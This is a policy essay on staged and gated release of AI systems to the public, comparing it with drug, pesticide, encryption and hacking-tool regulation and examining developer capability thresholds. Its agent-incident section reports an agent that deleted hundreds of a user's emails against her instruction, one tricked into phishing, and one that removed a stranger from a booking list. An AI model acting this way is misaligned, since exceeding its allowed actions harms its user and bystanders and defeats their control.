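# Staged and controlled release of powerful AI systems to non-specialist users

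## What it means to release an AI system, and to whom

Releasing an AI system means letting people outside the company that built it use it. The developer decides how widely to share it. It can keep the system for its own staff, give a few partners access, sell access to any paying customer, or publish the files so that anyone can run the system on their own machine. This choice is partly commercial, but it is also about safety, because the most capable systems are dual-use, meaning useful for both legitimate and harmful ends. A system that finds security flaws for people who repair software finds them just as well for criminals. The decision is hardest when the users are non-specialists, as most of the public are. These users have no training in AI or in the field where the system could do harm, and the developer has not vetted them.

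### The parts of a system

A product such as ChatGPT is built around a model, a program that has learned patterns from very large amounts of data. The model's weights, the numbers that set the strength of each connection in its neural network, store what it has learned. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific survey chaired by Yoshua Bengio and backed by 29 governments, distinguishes the model from the system around it. GPT-5, for example, is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, content processing, web access and links to other applications.

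A model's scaffold is the code that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts. An agent is a model whose scaffold lets it pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision. A safeguard is a measure that keeps users from accessing a model's dangerous capabilities. Examples include training the model to refuse, running a separate classifier that blocks certain text, and monitoring accounts. The classifier and the account monitoring are not part of the weights, so a person who obtains only the weights does not get them.

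The same survey uses "release" only for giving others access to the model and calls the launch of a finished product "deployment". In ordinary speech, "release" covers both, and this wider sense suits members of the public, who encounter only the product.

### From internal use to open weights

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels of release, whereas public argument often recognizes only open and closed. The levels are: fully closed, staged release, hosted access through a simple interface, access through an API (an application programming interface, which lets a customer's own software send queries to the model), downloadable, and fully open with training data and code included. Staged release, which OpenAI used for its language model GPT-2 in 2019, is more a timetable than a kind of access, since a staged system is at one of the other levels at any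 given moment. Gating means making access depend on a condition such as identity, profession or approval, and a developer can gate a hosted system, an API or a download.

For current products the gradient comes down to five forms. They differ most in what the developer keeps hold of after launch.

| Form of release | What the developer can see | What it can change | What it can withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
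| Internal use | All use by its own staff | Everything | Everything |
| Vetted partners, with the model on the developer's servers | Who the partners are and what they ask | Model, safeguards, terms of use | Access for one partner or all |
| Paid API | Queries and the paying account, but often not the person behind them | Model, filters, rate limits | An account, a capability or the whole service |
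| Consumer app | Conversations and accounts | Model, safeguards, scaffold, interface | An account, a capability or the whole service |
| Open weights | Almost nothing after the download | Later versions only | Nothing |

OpenAI used three of these forms within a few months of 2026. In June it offered GPT-5.6 to a "small group of trusted partners" (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI launches a limited preview of GPT-5.6*). The Trump administration had requested the restriction, according to ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026). In November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 to paying ChatGPT subscribers and through the API on the same day, but not to free accounts, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI just launched GPT-6.2*. API access differs from app access because API customers can write their own scaffold, and the people using the model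 may be those customers' own customers. Outsiders know very little about internal use, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists among the main gaps in the evidence.

The main distinction is between open weights and all other forms of release. Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, explains that a model is both a tool and information, stored in a file that people can inspect and copy. Publishing the weights gives away both. Under structured access, people can use the tool, ideally on the developer's own servers, but never receive the file. Shevlane compares this to a keycard that opens certain rooms of a building.

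Controlled release needs two sets of controls. Use controls govern who may use the system and for what. Some are technical, such as a filter on outputs. Others are procedural, such as refusing customers who want to use the model to diagnose patients if the developer does not want it used that way. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from altering the model or building their own version. Without them, technical use controls offer little protection, because a user with the weights can retrain the model to remove its restrictions.

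Shevlane thinks a developer cannot publish just enough of a model to allow the good uses. His example is DialoGPT, a chatbot from Microsoft researchers who worried about its offensive outputs. They published the model but left out the last piece of code it needed to produce text. The chatbot was unusable without that code, but users who found a substitute online had a fully working version. A developer also cannot take information back once it has shared it, or stop the first recipients from passing it on.

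*Beyond the Binary* (2026) argues for a form of release between open and closed, in which only credentialed researchers may download the most capable models. Its precedents are dbGaP and the UK Biobank, two repositories that give approved scientists access to sensitive biomedical data. Solaiman had already questioned how well gated downloads prevent wider sharing, since researchers share within their circles and the developer cannot monitor it. Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service and planned to publish the weights later, but they leaked after 12 days. Solaiman still considers gating a useful barrier. That seems fair when misuse of the model would only be a nuisance, but gating gives little protection for a model that could help with a weapon, because one careless recipient can leak it.

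Publishing a model's weights does not by itself let everyone use it. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes release, which makes a component available, from access, which is whether a given person can use it. It estimates that running Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on one's own hardware took at least eight specialised chips, at an upfront cost of about $200,000 before servers. Small models trained to imitate DeepSeek's R1, by contrast, could run on a personal computer. A non-specialist who lacks the hardware or patience to run an open model will more likely use one through a third party's app, and that third party decides which safeguards to keep.

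The standard objection to structured access is that it leaves a few companies deciding who may use a powerful technology. Shevlane replies that publishing a model does not spread control over its use, because each user can do what they like with it but has no say over what anyone else does. He also doubts that the weak gain most from unrestricted access, since the police would still be the ones making arrests even if everyone could buy handcuffs. Both points are good, but they do not show that the companies will choose well. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) criticizes the frameworks of Solaiman and Shevlane for treating access as a developer's decision about its own interface, and proposes that regulators run the tiers of access instead. This is a little unfair to Shevlane, who wrote that governments or civil society bodies could set the standards, but in practice developers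 have made most access decisions themselves.

### Why the general public is a separate case

A penetration tester who asks a model for an exploit can run it and see whether it works. A person who asks about a drug interaction or a tax rule usually can't check the answer, which is often why they asked. A fluent wrong answer that would waste a minute of an expert's time may therefore do a layperson much more harm. People also tend to trust a system's output without enough scrutiny, even in the face of contradictions. *AI Safety Report 2026*, heise online's news summary of the international survey, describes early findings on this habit, known as "automation bias".

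The next difficulty is the number of users. When OpenAI first sold access to GPT-3, it approved users and reviewed sensitive applications case by case. It allowed keyword extraction and prohibited spam, but a tool for writing social media posts needed a decision. Each review takes work, so a developer can vet a few hundred security firms but not everyone who wants help with a cover letter. Safeguards for a consumer product therefore have to work even when the developer knows nothing about the user.

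Some members of the public who sign up to use an AI system mean harm, and they are hard to tell apart from other users at sign-up. A chat window lets a nurse or a shopkeeper use a model without technical skill, but it also helps less technical malicious users, as Solaiman and colleagues point out. Lack of skill used to stop some attackers, but it is becoming less of a barrier. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* describes underground markets that sell ready-made AI tools for attacks. The public also includes people in distress. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), written with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, reports that language models have played a part in suicides, sometimes by supporting a vulnerable person's harmful beliefs and plans. It recommends trials of mental-health effects with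 a cautious, gradual rollout, as in clinical trials.

### One inbox, three risks

In February 2026 Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, asked an agent to suggest which of her emails to archive or delete, and told it not to act until she said so. The agent was OpenClaw, open-source software that she ran on her own Mac mini, and the routine had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was far larger, and its size triggered compaction, the step in which an agent summarises its earlier text to make room for more. The summary left out her instruction to wait, and the agent deleted and archived hundreds of messages. Yue could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer to kill the processes, as she recounts in Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails*.

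Here a system acted outside its instructions. A warning would not have helped, since Yue knew the danger and had given the right order. But her order existed only as text in the model's working memory, where it could vanish. A remedy has to be somewhere the model cannot lose it. For instance, the email account could let the agent read and label messages but not delete them, and the user could have a stop button that works from a phone. The *Singapore Consensus* calls these principles least privilege and interruptibility. Afterwards the agent wrote "show the plan, get explicit approval" into its permanent notes. That is better than nothing, but it is still text for the model to read, and no other program enforces it.

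Yue also made an error, which she called a "rookie mistake". The Indian Express' *When AI agents misfire* attributes the loss to technical limits combined with overconfidence, because the agent's success on the test inbox had led her to trust it too much. Warnings and cautious defaults do help users who make mistakes. In *Claude can help manage your email inbox*, Egbon (2026) advises people who connect Anthropic's assistant Claude to their email not to let it send anything without their approval. If the product requires approval by default, it also protects people who never read that advice.

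Suppose the owner of the agent is a fraudster who wants it to write convincing messages that appear to come from a bank, and the system does exactly as he asks. Warnings and confirmation screens won't stop him, because he will click through them and approve every step. A model that refuses, monitoring that detects the pattern, or a company that closes his account can stop him. All of these safeguards become harder to apply as release moves towards open weights, and if he runs the model on his own machine, he has no account that a company could close.

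An attacker may also be a stranger who writes to an honest owner. Fadilpašić (2026), in *OpenClaw AI agent tricked into phishing attacks, with user data compromised*, describes an agent that was about as gullible as people are. Checking the owner's identity does not prevent this, but limiting what the agent may read and send reduces the damage. The victim can also be a bystander. According to Bonk (2026), in *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system*, an agent removed somebody from a waiting list, and no warning to the agent's owner could have protected that person.

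### Open to all, open with conditions, or withheld

A developer can release a finished system to everyone, release it with conditions, or withhold it. OpenAI did all three in the autumn of 2026. It released GPT-6.2 to anyone who pays, which counts as general availability because the company learns nothing about customers' intentions from their payment. It released GPT-6 Cyber, a model that finds and exploits security flaws, only to vetted customers, as NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating* reported. It withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because the model fell short at "staying within scope and authorization", as OpenAI told Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Vetting customers makes sense when the worry is who will use a model, but it would have done little for GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model would have had the same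 fault even with honest customers.

If a developer releases a system that it should have held back, much of the harm can fall on people who never used it. How much the developer can then repair depends on the form of release. It can switch off a hosted service the same day, but it cannot recall published weights. How serious the mistake is depends on marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what existing tools already make possible. Releasing a system that gives a thief no new options does little harm, even if its abilities look alarming.

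Withholding a system that is safe enough to release also does harm, which is harder to see because it consists of benefits that never happen. OpenAI reports that its researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 unknown flaws in the Firefox browser that its maker, Mozilla, classed as high severity, and that the company sent 304 critical findings about Linux, with proposed patches, to the people who maintain it. OpenAI's own staff did that work, so finding those flaws did not require a release. The case for letting outsiders use the model rests on all the other software that OpenAI's staff will never examine. Caution over GPT-6.1 did only modest harm, since subscribers waited a little under two months for its successor.

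Conditions on access can shut out legitimate users and still let in criminals. A check strict enough to stop a patient criminal with borrowed credentials will also turn away students, volunteers who maintain small open-source projects, and clinics with no security department, all of whom have few other places to go for help. Loosening the check lets in more of these users, but also more criminals.

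## How medicines, pesticides, encryption and hacking tools came to be restricted or freely sold

Long before AI, regulators and sellers had to choose between shutting out legitimate users and letting in dangerous ones. In the United States, sales of some medicines, pesticides, encryption products and commercial hacking tools are, or once were, restricted. The reasons for imposing or lifting these restrictions varied widely between products.

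### Medicines

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires a prescription for any drug that people cannot use safely without a professional's supervision. To sell such a drug over the counter, a company must show that consumers can choose and use it correctly from the label alone. In slides for its outside advisers, the FDA added that the product should have low potential for misuse and abuse.

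The evidence comes mainly from three kinds of study, which the FDA (2023) explained in its briefing on Opill, a daily contraceptive pill. In a label-comprehension study, 300 to 600 people answer questions about imaginary customers with the label in front of them. In a self-selection study, people say whether the drug is right for them, and a clinician often checks the answer against their medical history. In an actual-use study, people take the drug home and use it for weeks or months.

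The company and the FDA agree on targets in advance, usually 90% for the most important warnings. The lower end of the result's 95% confidence interval, the range of values that fits the data, has to meet the target. If 92% of a small sample understand a warning but the interval runs from 88% to 95%, the label misses a 90% target. For self-selection, the FDA cares most about the share of unsuitable people who correctly turn the drug down. This is D/(B+D), where D is the number who turn it down and B is the number who wrongly think it is right for them.

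Opill shows why overall accuracy is a poor substitute for that score. Its active ingredient, norgestrel, had been a prescription contraceptive since 1973. In *Evaluation of consumer self-selection of a proposed over-the-counter, progestin-only daily oral contraceptive*, Sober, Bradford and colleagues had 1,772 people read the label and decide whether the pill suited them. It suited 1,670 of them, so 94% of the answers would have been right even if everyone had ignored the label and said yes. Of the 102 people it did not suit, only 66 (65%) turned it down.

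The other results were mixed. In the label study of 477 people, comprehension missed the target on seven of 14 key messages. Only 84% understood that nobody who has had breast cancer should take the pill, and many confused this with a milder instruction to ask a doctor about other cancers. The published version, *Label comprehension study for a proposed over-the-counter progestin-only pill*, counts nine messages as meeting the target. The counts differ partly because FDA reviewers reread participants' answers and marked more of them wrong. Women who had had breast cancer did much better, and 199 of 205 turned the pill down. That is reassuring, but only 5% of the women in that study had limited literacy, compared with about 30% of likely customers.

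In the actual-use study, 883 people took Opill for up to 24 weeks. Laurora, Henrie and colleagues found in *Evaluation of adherence to a daily progestin-only pill* that 85% of them reported at least 85% adherence to the daily schedule. But about a third of participants claimed to have taken more tablets than they had received, so FDA reviewers doubted all of the study's data about use. The agency now expects companies to test their self-reporting methods before a study begins, according to HBW Insight's *After 'Most Difficult Part' Of Opill Decision, FDA Expects Pre-Study Tests*.

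The FDA's advisers still voted unanimously for Opill, and the agency approved it in July 2023. Healio's *FDA advisers unanimously support approval of over-the-counter birth control pill* (2023) quotes one argument from the meeting, that the risk of unintended pregnancy was real but lower than with other over-the-counter methods. Condoms and spermicides fail more than 10% of users in the first year of typical use. Even without the improbable records, the FDA estimated 4.4 pregnancies per 100 women per year for Opill, with an interval from 1.9 to 8.8. This argument from marginal risk is sound for pregnancy, but it doesn't address the risk to women who take the pill despite a history of breast cancer. The approval therefore also depended on few women having that history and on most of them heeding the label.

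Merck wanted to sell lovastatin, a cholesterol-lowering drug, over the counter to people at moderate risk of heart disease. Buyers had to be men aged at least 45 or women aged at least 55, with LDL cholesterol between 130 and 170 mg/dL and one further risk factor. FDA advisers voted 20–3 against the proposal in 2005, according to The Hospitalist's *FDA Panels Vote Against Lovastatin's OTC Switch*, and several of them would have preferred to keep the drug behind the pharmacist's counter. Merck then rewrote the label and tried again with a study called SELECT, in which more than 1,400 people examined the package in a simulated shop and could ask a pharmacist questions.

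MDedge's *FDA Panel Rejects OTC Switch for Lovastatin* reported that about 72% of participants decided correctly whether to take the drug. In one group of 662 people, 439 rightly decided against it, 34 rightly chose it, and the other 189 decided wrongly. About a quarter of participants would have taken the pills without being at high enough risk to need them, according to KFF Health News' *FDA Panel Rejects Merck Statin Mevacor for OTC Status*. The consumer group Public Citizen testified that 29% of the women who thought they qualified were under 55, and that some were young enough to become pregnant while taking a drug that can harm a fetus. Nearly a third of the buyers who already took a cholesterol drug said they would add lovastatin to it.

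The advisers mostly agreed that lovastatin was safe and effective, but in December 2007 they voted 10–2, with one abstention, against selling it without a prescription. The FDA, which had already refused Merck twice, refused again in January 2008. In one of the earlier refusals, it had asked for better compliance with the warning about muscle damage, after a study in which 75% of people with muscle pain made the right decision about whether to continue, according to FDAnews' *FDA Reviewers Indicate Mevacor OTC Switch Application Not Convincing*. I doubt that Merck's customers were worse readers than Opill's, but they had a harder question to answer. Most people know whether they have had breast cancer, but few know their LDL cholesterol. A mistake could also leave a high-risk patient on a weak dose with no doctor watching, worse off than under the prescription system.

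Naloxone nasal spray, which reverses opioid overdoses, requires far less of its user. When the FDA (2026) approved another over-the-counter version, it noted that the spray is safe even if the person has taken no opioids. A bystander who gives it unnecessarily therefore does little harm, and waiting for a professional may delay treatment until it is too late.

The FDA's *Nonprescription Drug Product With an Additional Condition for Nonprescription Use* (2024) created a way to sell drugs without a prescription when a label alone cannot make them safe. Customers must first complete an extra step, such as a questionnaire. The company must run that step as the FDA approved it and report any failures to the agency. The FDA's main estimate is that customers would save $33.62 per purchase by not seeing a doctor, though its range of estimates starts at zero.

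In the TACTiC study of a second statin, rosuvastatin, 1,196 people used a web app that calculated their heart risk and told them whether they qualified for the drug. The app's result matched a clinician's assessment for 90.7% of them, according to Healio's *Web app can help patients determine if they qualify for a statin* (2024). The comparison with lovastatin's 72% is rough because the drugs and participants differed, and only 4.1% of TACTiC participants had limited literacy, according to the American College of Cardiology's *TACTiC* (2024). Still, it makes sense that people do better when software calculates their risk.

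The new route has started slowly. FDA's *Nonprescription Drug Product With an Additional Condition for Nonprescription Use* (2025) postponed the rule for a second time, and the agency had approved no drug under the rule when it wrote *7 Things to Know About the Nonprescription Drug Product*. An industry consultant quoted in RAPS's *FDA officials tout open door policy* expects AstraZeneca, the maker of rosuvastatin, to apply first.

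Marty Makary, the head of the FDA, wants to move faster and has said that "everything should be over-the-counter" unless it is addictive, unsafe or needs monitoring, according to Bloomberg Government's *FDA Push for Nonprescription Drugs Risks Cost Shift to Consumers* (2026). He also thinks it makes no sense to require that every pill be studied to see whether people can follow its instructions, the benefits company MedBen (2026) reported. He may be right about simple products, but without such a study nobody would have known that seven of the 14 messages on Opill's label missed their targets, even after the company had revised it.

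### Pesticides

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) restricts a pesticide if it could cause unreasonable harm to people or the environment even when users follow the label. The agency relies mostly on toxicity tests and records of accidents, and it sets stricter cut-offs for products meant for homes. Only a certified applicator, or in most cases someone working under one, may use a restricted pesticide. Commercial applicators have to pass a written exam, and farmers can be certified to treat their own land.

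The EPA can restrict some uses of a pesticide without restricting others. Farmers need certification to spray permethrin on crops, because runoff kills fish and other aquatic life, but anyone can buy household permethrin products.

Certifying that people know the rules does not ensure that they follow them. In the mid-1990s, unlicensed exterminators sprayed methyl parathion, a restricted insecticide for cotton fields, inside hundreds of homes in Mississippi. Paraquat, a weedkiller, is so toxic that one sip can kill. The EPA counted 17 deaths from accidental swallowing since 2000, three involving children, after people had poured it into drinks containers. The agency responded with special training and with sealed packaging that releases the liquid only into spraying equipment. The packaging seems to me the better measure because it works even when the user paid no attention to the training.

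### Encryption

For most of the Cold War and some years after it, the US government treated strong encryption as a weapon. Americans could use it at home, but a company needed a licence to export it. In the 1990s, products that companies could export easily were mostly limited to 40-bit keys. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so a 40-bit key has 2^40 possibilities, or about a trillion, and a 128-bit key has 2^88 times as many. In January 1997 Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, broke a 40-bit key in three and a half hours with about 250 workstations.

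The controls were also hard to apply because encryption is information. In 1994 the State Department decided that Bruce Schneier's textbook *Applied Cryptography* could be exported freely, including its printed source code, but that a floppy disk containing the same code needed a licence. Anyone abroad with the book could type in the code.

Hoffman and colleagues (1999), in *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products in the Face of U.S. Export Regulations*, counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. American firms were losing sales to these products, and the government was also fighting programmers in court over whether source code counts as speech. In January 2000 the Commerce Department let companies export retail encryption of any key length to most of the world after a one-time review. People who published encryption source code openly only had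 to notify the government.

Nobody had shown that encryption was harmless, and police and intelligence agencies still worried about criminals using it, as some do today. But the restriction mainly hurt American companies and their honest customers, because criminals abroad could get strong encryption elsewhere. It also left software vulnerable long after it ended. In 2015 researchers showed with an attack called FREAK that they could force many websites and browsers to fall back on the weak "export" keys of the 1990s, which programmers had never removed.

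### Hacking tools

Penetration testers attack their clients' computers, with permission, to find weak points. Many of them use Cobalt Strike, a commercial program that controls machines after a break-in. Criminals want it for the same reason, so the seller, Fortra, vets buyers before it grants a licence. Each licensed copy carries a number that can identify the customer if it turns up in an attack.

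Criminals got Cobalt Strike anyway, mostly by stripping the licence checks out of leaked copies. In 2022 Google researchers found cracked copies of 34 versions in circulation. Microsoft linked these copies to more than 68 ransomware attacks on healthcare organisations in over 19 countries. In 2023 Microsoft, Fortra and Health-ISAC, a health-sector security group, won a US court order to take down servers that ran them. In 2024 police in several countries reported 690 internet addresses to the providers hosting them, and 593 were offline by the end of the week.

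Fortra said in 2025 that unauthorised copies of Cobalt Strike had fallen by 80% in two years. This is the company's own figure, and it leaves out criminals who switched to other programs, including several who moved to Sliver, a free tool that anyone can download without vetting. Buyer vetting alone did not keep Cobalt Strike away from ransomware gangs, but vetting combined with lawsuits, takedowns and traceable copies does seem to have made it less convenient for them.

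### Four shared questions

Each of these decisions depended on how well users could judge whether the product suited them, how much harm a mistake could do, whether anyone could trace and recall the product, and what alternatives users had.

| Product | Can users tell whether it is for them? | How bad is an error or misuse? | Can anyone trace and recall it? | What are the substitutes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
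| Over-the-counter medicines | Studies measure this | Mostly hurts the user | Yes, by lot number, until someone takes it | A doctor's prescription, or weaker products |
| Restricted pesticides | After training, mostly | Can poison neighbours and wildlife | Partly, through sales records | Less toxic products |
| Encryption | Yes, for most purposes | Honest error does little harm, but criminals can hide messages | No | Hundreds of foreign products by 1999 |
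| Cobalt Strike | Yes, for trained testers | Can shut down a hospital | A copy can be traced to a customer but not recalled | Free tools such as Sliver |

A product can be sold freely without meeting every criterion for open sale. The government lifted restrictions on encryption largely because substitutes existed, even though encryption could not be recalled once released. Naloxone can be made available to people who misjudge its use, because their errors do so little harm. Lovastatin was relatively safe, but too many people misjudged whether they needed it. Substitutes can also count against open sale, as they did when lovastatin threatened to replace a doctor's care.

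A self-selection study measures honest mistakes, so the FDA could not use one to assess the risk that someone will buy the drug to poison another person. The vetting of Cobalt Strike's buyers is meant to catch bad intent, but it has the weakest record of the four cases. This matters for AI because developers have to worry about both confused and malicious users.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

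A medicine has a short list of approved uses, so a clinician can sort people into suitable and unsuitable. Nobody could do this for a chatbot that answers legal questions, writes code and comforts the lonely. The method still works for one use at a time. A developer could recruit people with worrying symptoms, let them ask the chatbot for advice, and calculate what share of those who needed a doctor decided to see one, which is D/(B+D) again. Permethrin is a useful precedent here too, because a hosted model can also offer one use to everyone and restrict another to trained people. But it is harder to keep a chatbot's uses separate, because a user can move from one to the next within a sentence, whereas a farmer has to load a sprayer first.

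AI products also change after launch. Opill's actual-use study used version F of its label, the later label study used version G, and the company asked the FDA to approve version H. The versions differed by a few sentences, but FDA reviewers warned that scores from an older version of the pill's leaflet might be of little use in judging the current one. A developer may alter a model's training, safeguards and tools several times a year, and a customer can add tools that the developer has never seen, so a single approval before launch would soon be out of date. But a developer can correct a hosted model for every user overnight, which a drug company cannot do with pills it has already sold.

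Medicines are a poor guide to open weights because a pill treats only one person, while a file can be copied to everyone who has enough hardware. Encryption and Cobalt Strike are much closer comparisons for published or stolen weights, but less close for a model that stays on the developer's servers. Cobalt Strike might have leaked far less if Fortra had kept the program on its own machines.

Encryption is also an imperfect precedent, and people who want open AI models sometimes rely on it too heavily. Strong encryption mainly protects its user, and foreign firms could write it from published mathematics. A new AI model may be useful for attack as well as defense, and it may have no equal for some months. The experience of 2000 shows that a restriction loses its purpose once substitutes are common, but not that it is pointless before then.

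### Licensing AI developers

The four regimes control a product, a sale or a user. Many proposals for AI would control the developer instead, much as governments license banks and nuclear operators. One reason is that only a few companies build the most capable models, while hundreds of millions of people use them.

In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) made the best-known argument that it is risky to wait for powerful models to cause harm and punish it afterwards. They gave three reasons. Dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, sometimes after release, when users find new ways to prompt a model or attach tools to it. Developers cannot reliably stop people from misusing a released model. Models also spread through open publication, theft or imitation, so a government that acts late may have nothing left to control.

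They proposed starting with safety standards that experts could update, and a duty to register and report to the government. The standards would include risk assessments before release, outside checks and monitoring after release. A regulator would then need a way to enforce them, such as fines or a licence that companies must hold to release a frontier model, or perhaps to train one. They thought a licence would be excessive for the models of 2023 but worth having if later models could threaten public safety on a large scale. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024), a later paper by an overlapping group, suggested that regulators begin with broad principles under close supervision and write detailed rules as they learn which practices work. That suits a field where testing methods change every year, but it gives the regulator a lot of discretion.

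This discretion worries people who fear regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the companies it regulates. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023), a direct reply to *Frontier AI Regulation*, argued that restricting the development of powerful models would concentrate power in the few companies with full access to them, and that the law should regulate harmful uses instead. Some contributors to *Frontier AI Regulation* worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which would have been among the first licence holders. Those affiliations are a fair reason to read the paper's argument carefully, though they do not refute it.

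Medicines offer a small example of how industry interests enter such rules. The Consumer Healthcare Products Association, which represents makers of over-the-counter drugs, welcomed the aims of the FDA's rule on extra steps. But CHPA (2024) objected that letting prescription and nonprescription versions be sold side by side would weaken the incentive to use the new route. It may be right about the incentive, but patients gain from having both versions.

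Supporters of licensing reply that a high threshold would cover only the few developers who train the largest models, so a start-up that adapts an existing model would need no licence. This answers most of the worry about small competitors. It does less to prevent regulatory capture, because a regulator that supervises only five or six companies will depend on them for data, expertise and quite possibly future staff. Publishing decisions and using independent testers would help limit capture.

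The threshold is itself hard to set. *Frontier AI Regulation* gave 10^26 operations of training computation as an example of a simple threshold. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, after two years a developer could match a model at the threshold with an eighth of the computation and need no licence. The government's 40-bit limit on encryption became outdated in a similar way, because computers got faster while the limit stayed the same.

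Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, defend using the amount of training computation as a first filter. A regulator can measure it before training starts, then use tests of the finished model to decide what the developer must do. This approach is sensible, although the filter would miss a small model with a dangerous speciality. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) point to the same weakness in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*. They argue that as training gets cheaper, more people will be able to build capable models, many of them beyond a licensing agency's reach, so society should focus on defending what attackers would target.

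A licence could slow that defence down. If a model can find flaws in software, hospitals and software maintainers cannot use it during the review, while attackers may have tools from somewhere else. The export rules of the 1990s show that this can happen, since they left honest users with weak encryption. Supporters of a licence can reply that a regulator could set itself a deadline and let defenders use the model during the review. The Commerce Department's one-time review in 2000 was a light version of the same idea. I find the objection about delay strong when attackers already have something comparable, but weak when the model is the first of its kind, because releasing it may give attackers an ability they lacked.

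## Capability thresholds and the tests behind them

For now, developers mostly decide for themselves whether their models are dangerous enough to need restrictions. The largest developers do this with capability thresholds. Each threshold describes a dangerous ability that a future model might have, such as helping an amateur make a known biological weapon. These developers have promised that if tests suggest a new model has that ability, they will strengthen its safeguards or not release it.

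Developers set capability thresholds by working backwards from a possible disaster. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, advises companies to write detailed scenarios that name the attacker, the techniques and each stage of the attack, then look for the stages where AI would help most. An earlier version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* defined its critical levels as the smallest set of abilities a model would need to cause severe harm through such a scenario.

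The harms in these scenarios are very large. OpenAI counts only harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A chatbot that gives bad medical advice or helps a fraudster imitate a bank may never come near such a threshold, so a model can stay below all of them and still be unsafe for many of its users.

### The thresholds of three developers

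OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds in each field, High and Critical. A model at High significantly increases a danger that already exists, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model at Critical creates a new kind of danger and needs safeguards even during development. A group of OpenAI's leaders reviews the test results and recommends what to do, and the company's leadership decides. The latest published version dates from April 2025, but OpenAI was rewriting it by August 2026, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

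Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect in July 2026, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons: CB-1 for known weapons and CB-2 for new ones. According to the summary *CB Threat Models*, a model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a weapon that could cause a catastrophe.

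In May 2026, Anthropic changed the wording of its CB-2 threshold, which used to describe a model that helps a moderately resourced team with expert backing. It now describes a model that could replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon, as ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* records. Anthropic calls the change a clarification and says it tracks the threat better. But the new wording seems to set a higher bar, because a model can help a team a great deal without replacing its best scientist. If a developer can reword a threshold as its models get closer to it, the promise attached to the threshold is weaker than it looks.

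When Anthropic introduced version 3 of the policy, it described the 2023 original as a set of if-then commitments, under which the company should add stricter safeguards if a model reached a certain level. The current version gives a larger role to risk reports, in which Anthropic explains the dangers and its protections, and includes a procedure for outside reviewers.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, defines Critical Capability Levels, the points at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without extra protection. According to the independent summary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the misuse levels cover cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Version 3.1 also adds Tracked Capability Levels in some fields. Google DeepMind (2025) says it applies protections before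 a model reaches a critical level, which is sensible because a test may not show that a model has crossed the level until after it has done so.

| Threshold | What the model can do | What follows for release |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI High, biology and chemistry | Give novices meaningful help with known weapons, compared with the tools of 2021 | OpenAI must first have strong safeguards against misuse and theft |
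| OpenAI Critical, biology and chemistry | Help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or carry out the full production of a threat without human intervention | Development stops until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| OpenAI High, cyber | Automate whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets, or automate the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws | As for High in biology, with added safeguards against the model itself for large-scale internal use |
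| OpenAI Critical, cyber | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a general goal | Development stops until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| Anthropic CB-1 | Significantly help people with basic training to make and use known weapons | Classifiers block dangerous requests, and Anthropic guards the weights more closely |
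| Anthropic CB-2 | Stand in for world-leading specialists in developing new weapons | Anthropic sets out the risk and its protections in a risk report |
| Google DeepMind critical levels for weapons and cyber | Give attackers enough help to add severe harm | A governance body must accept the case that the protections are adequate |

OpenAI's High and Anthropic's CB-1 thresholds concern nearly the same kind of person, someone with a little technical training and bad intentions. These thresholds matter most for a public release, since a product with hundreds of millions of users will have some who fit that description.

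OpenAI's cyber thresholds are harder to apply. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, calls the High threshold vague and the Critical threshold extremely high. It points out that the definition of High might miss a model that greatly strengthened human hackers but did not yet automate any of their work. It also considers misuse fairly low-stakes when the developer hosts the model, since small-scale misuse would probably come first and the company could then withdraw the model. This argument is good for cyberattacks, which criminals tend to repeat and which leave traces, but weaker for biology, where the first misuse anyone notices may already be an outbreak.

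### Question sets and expert judgement

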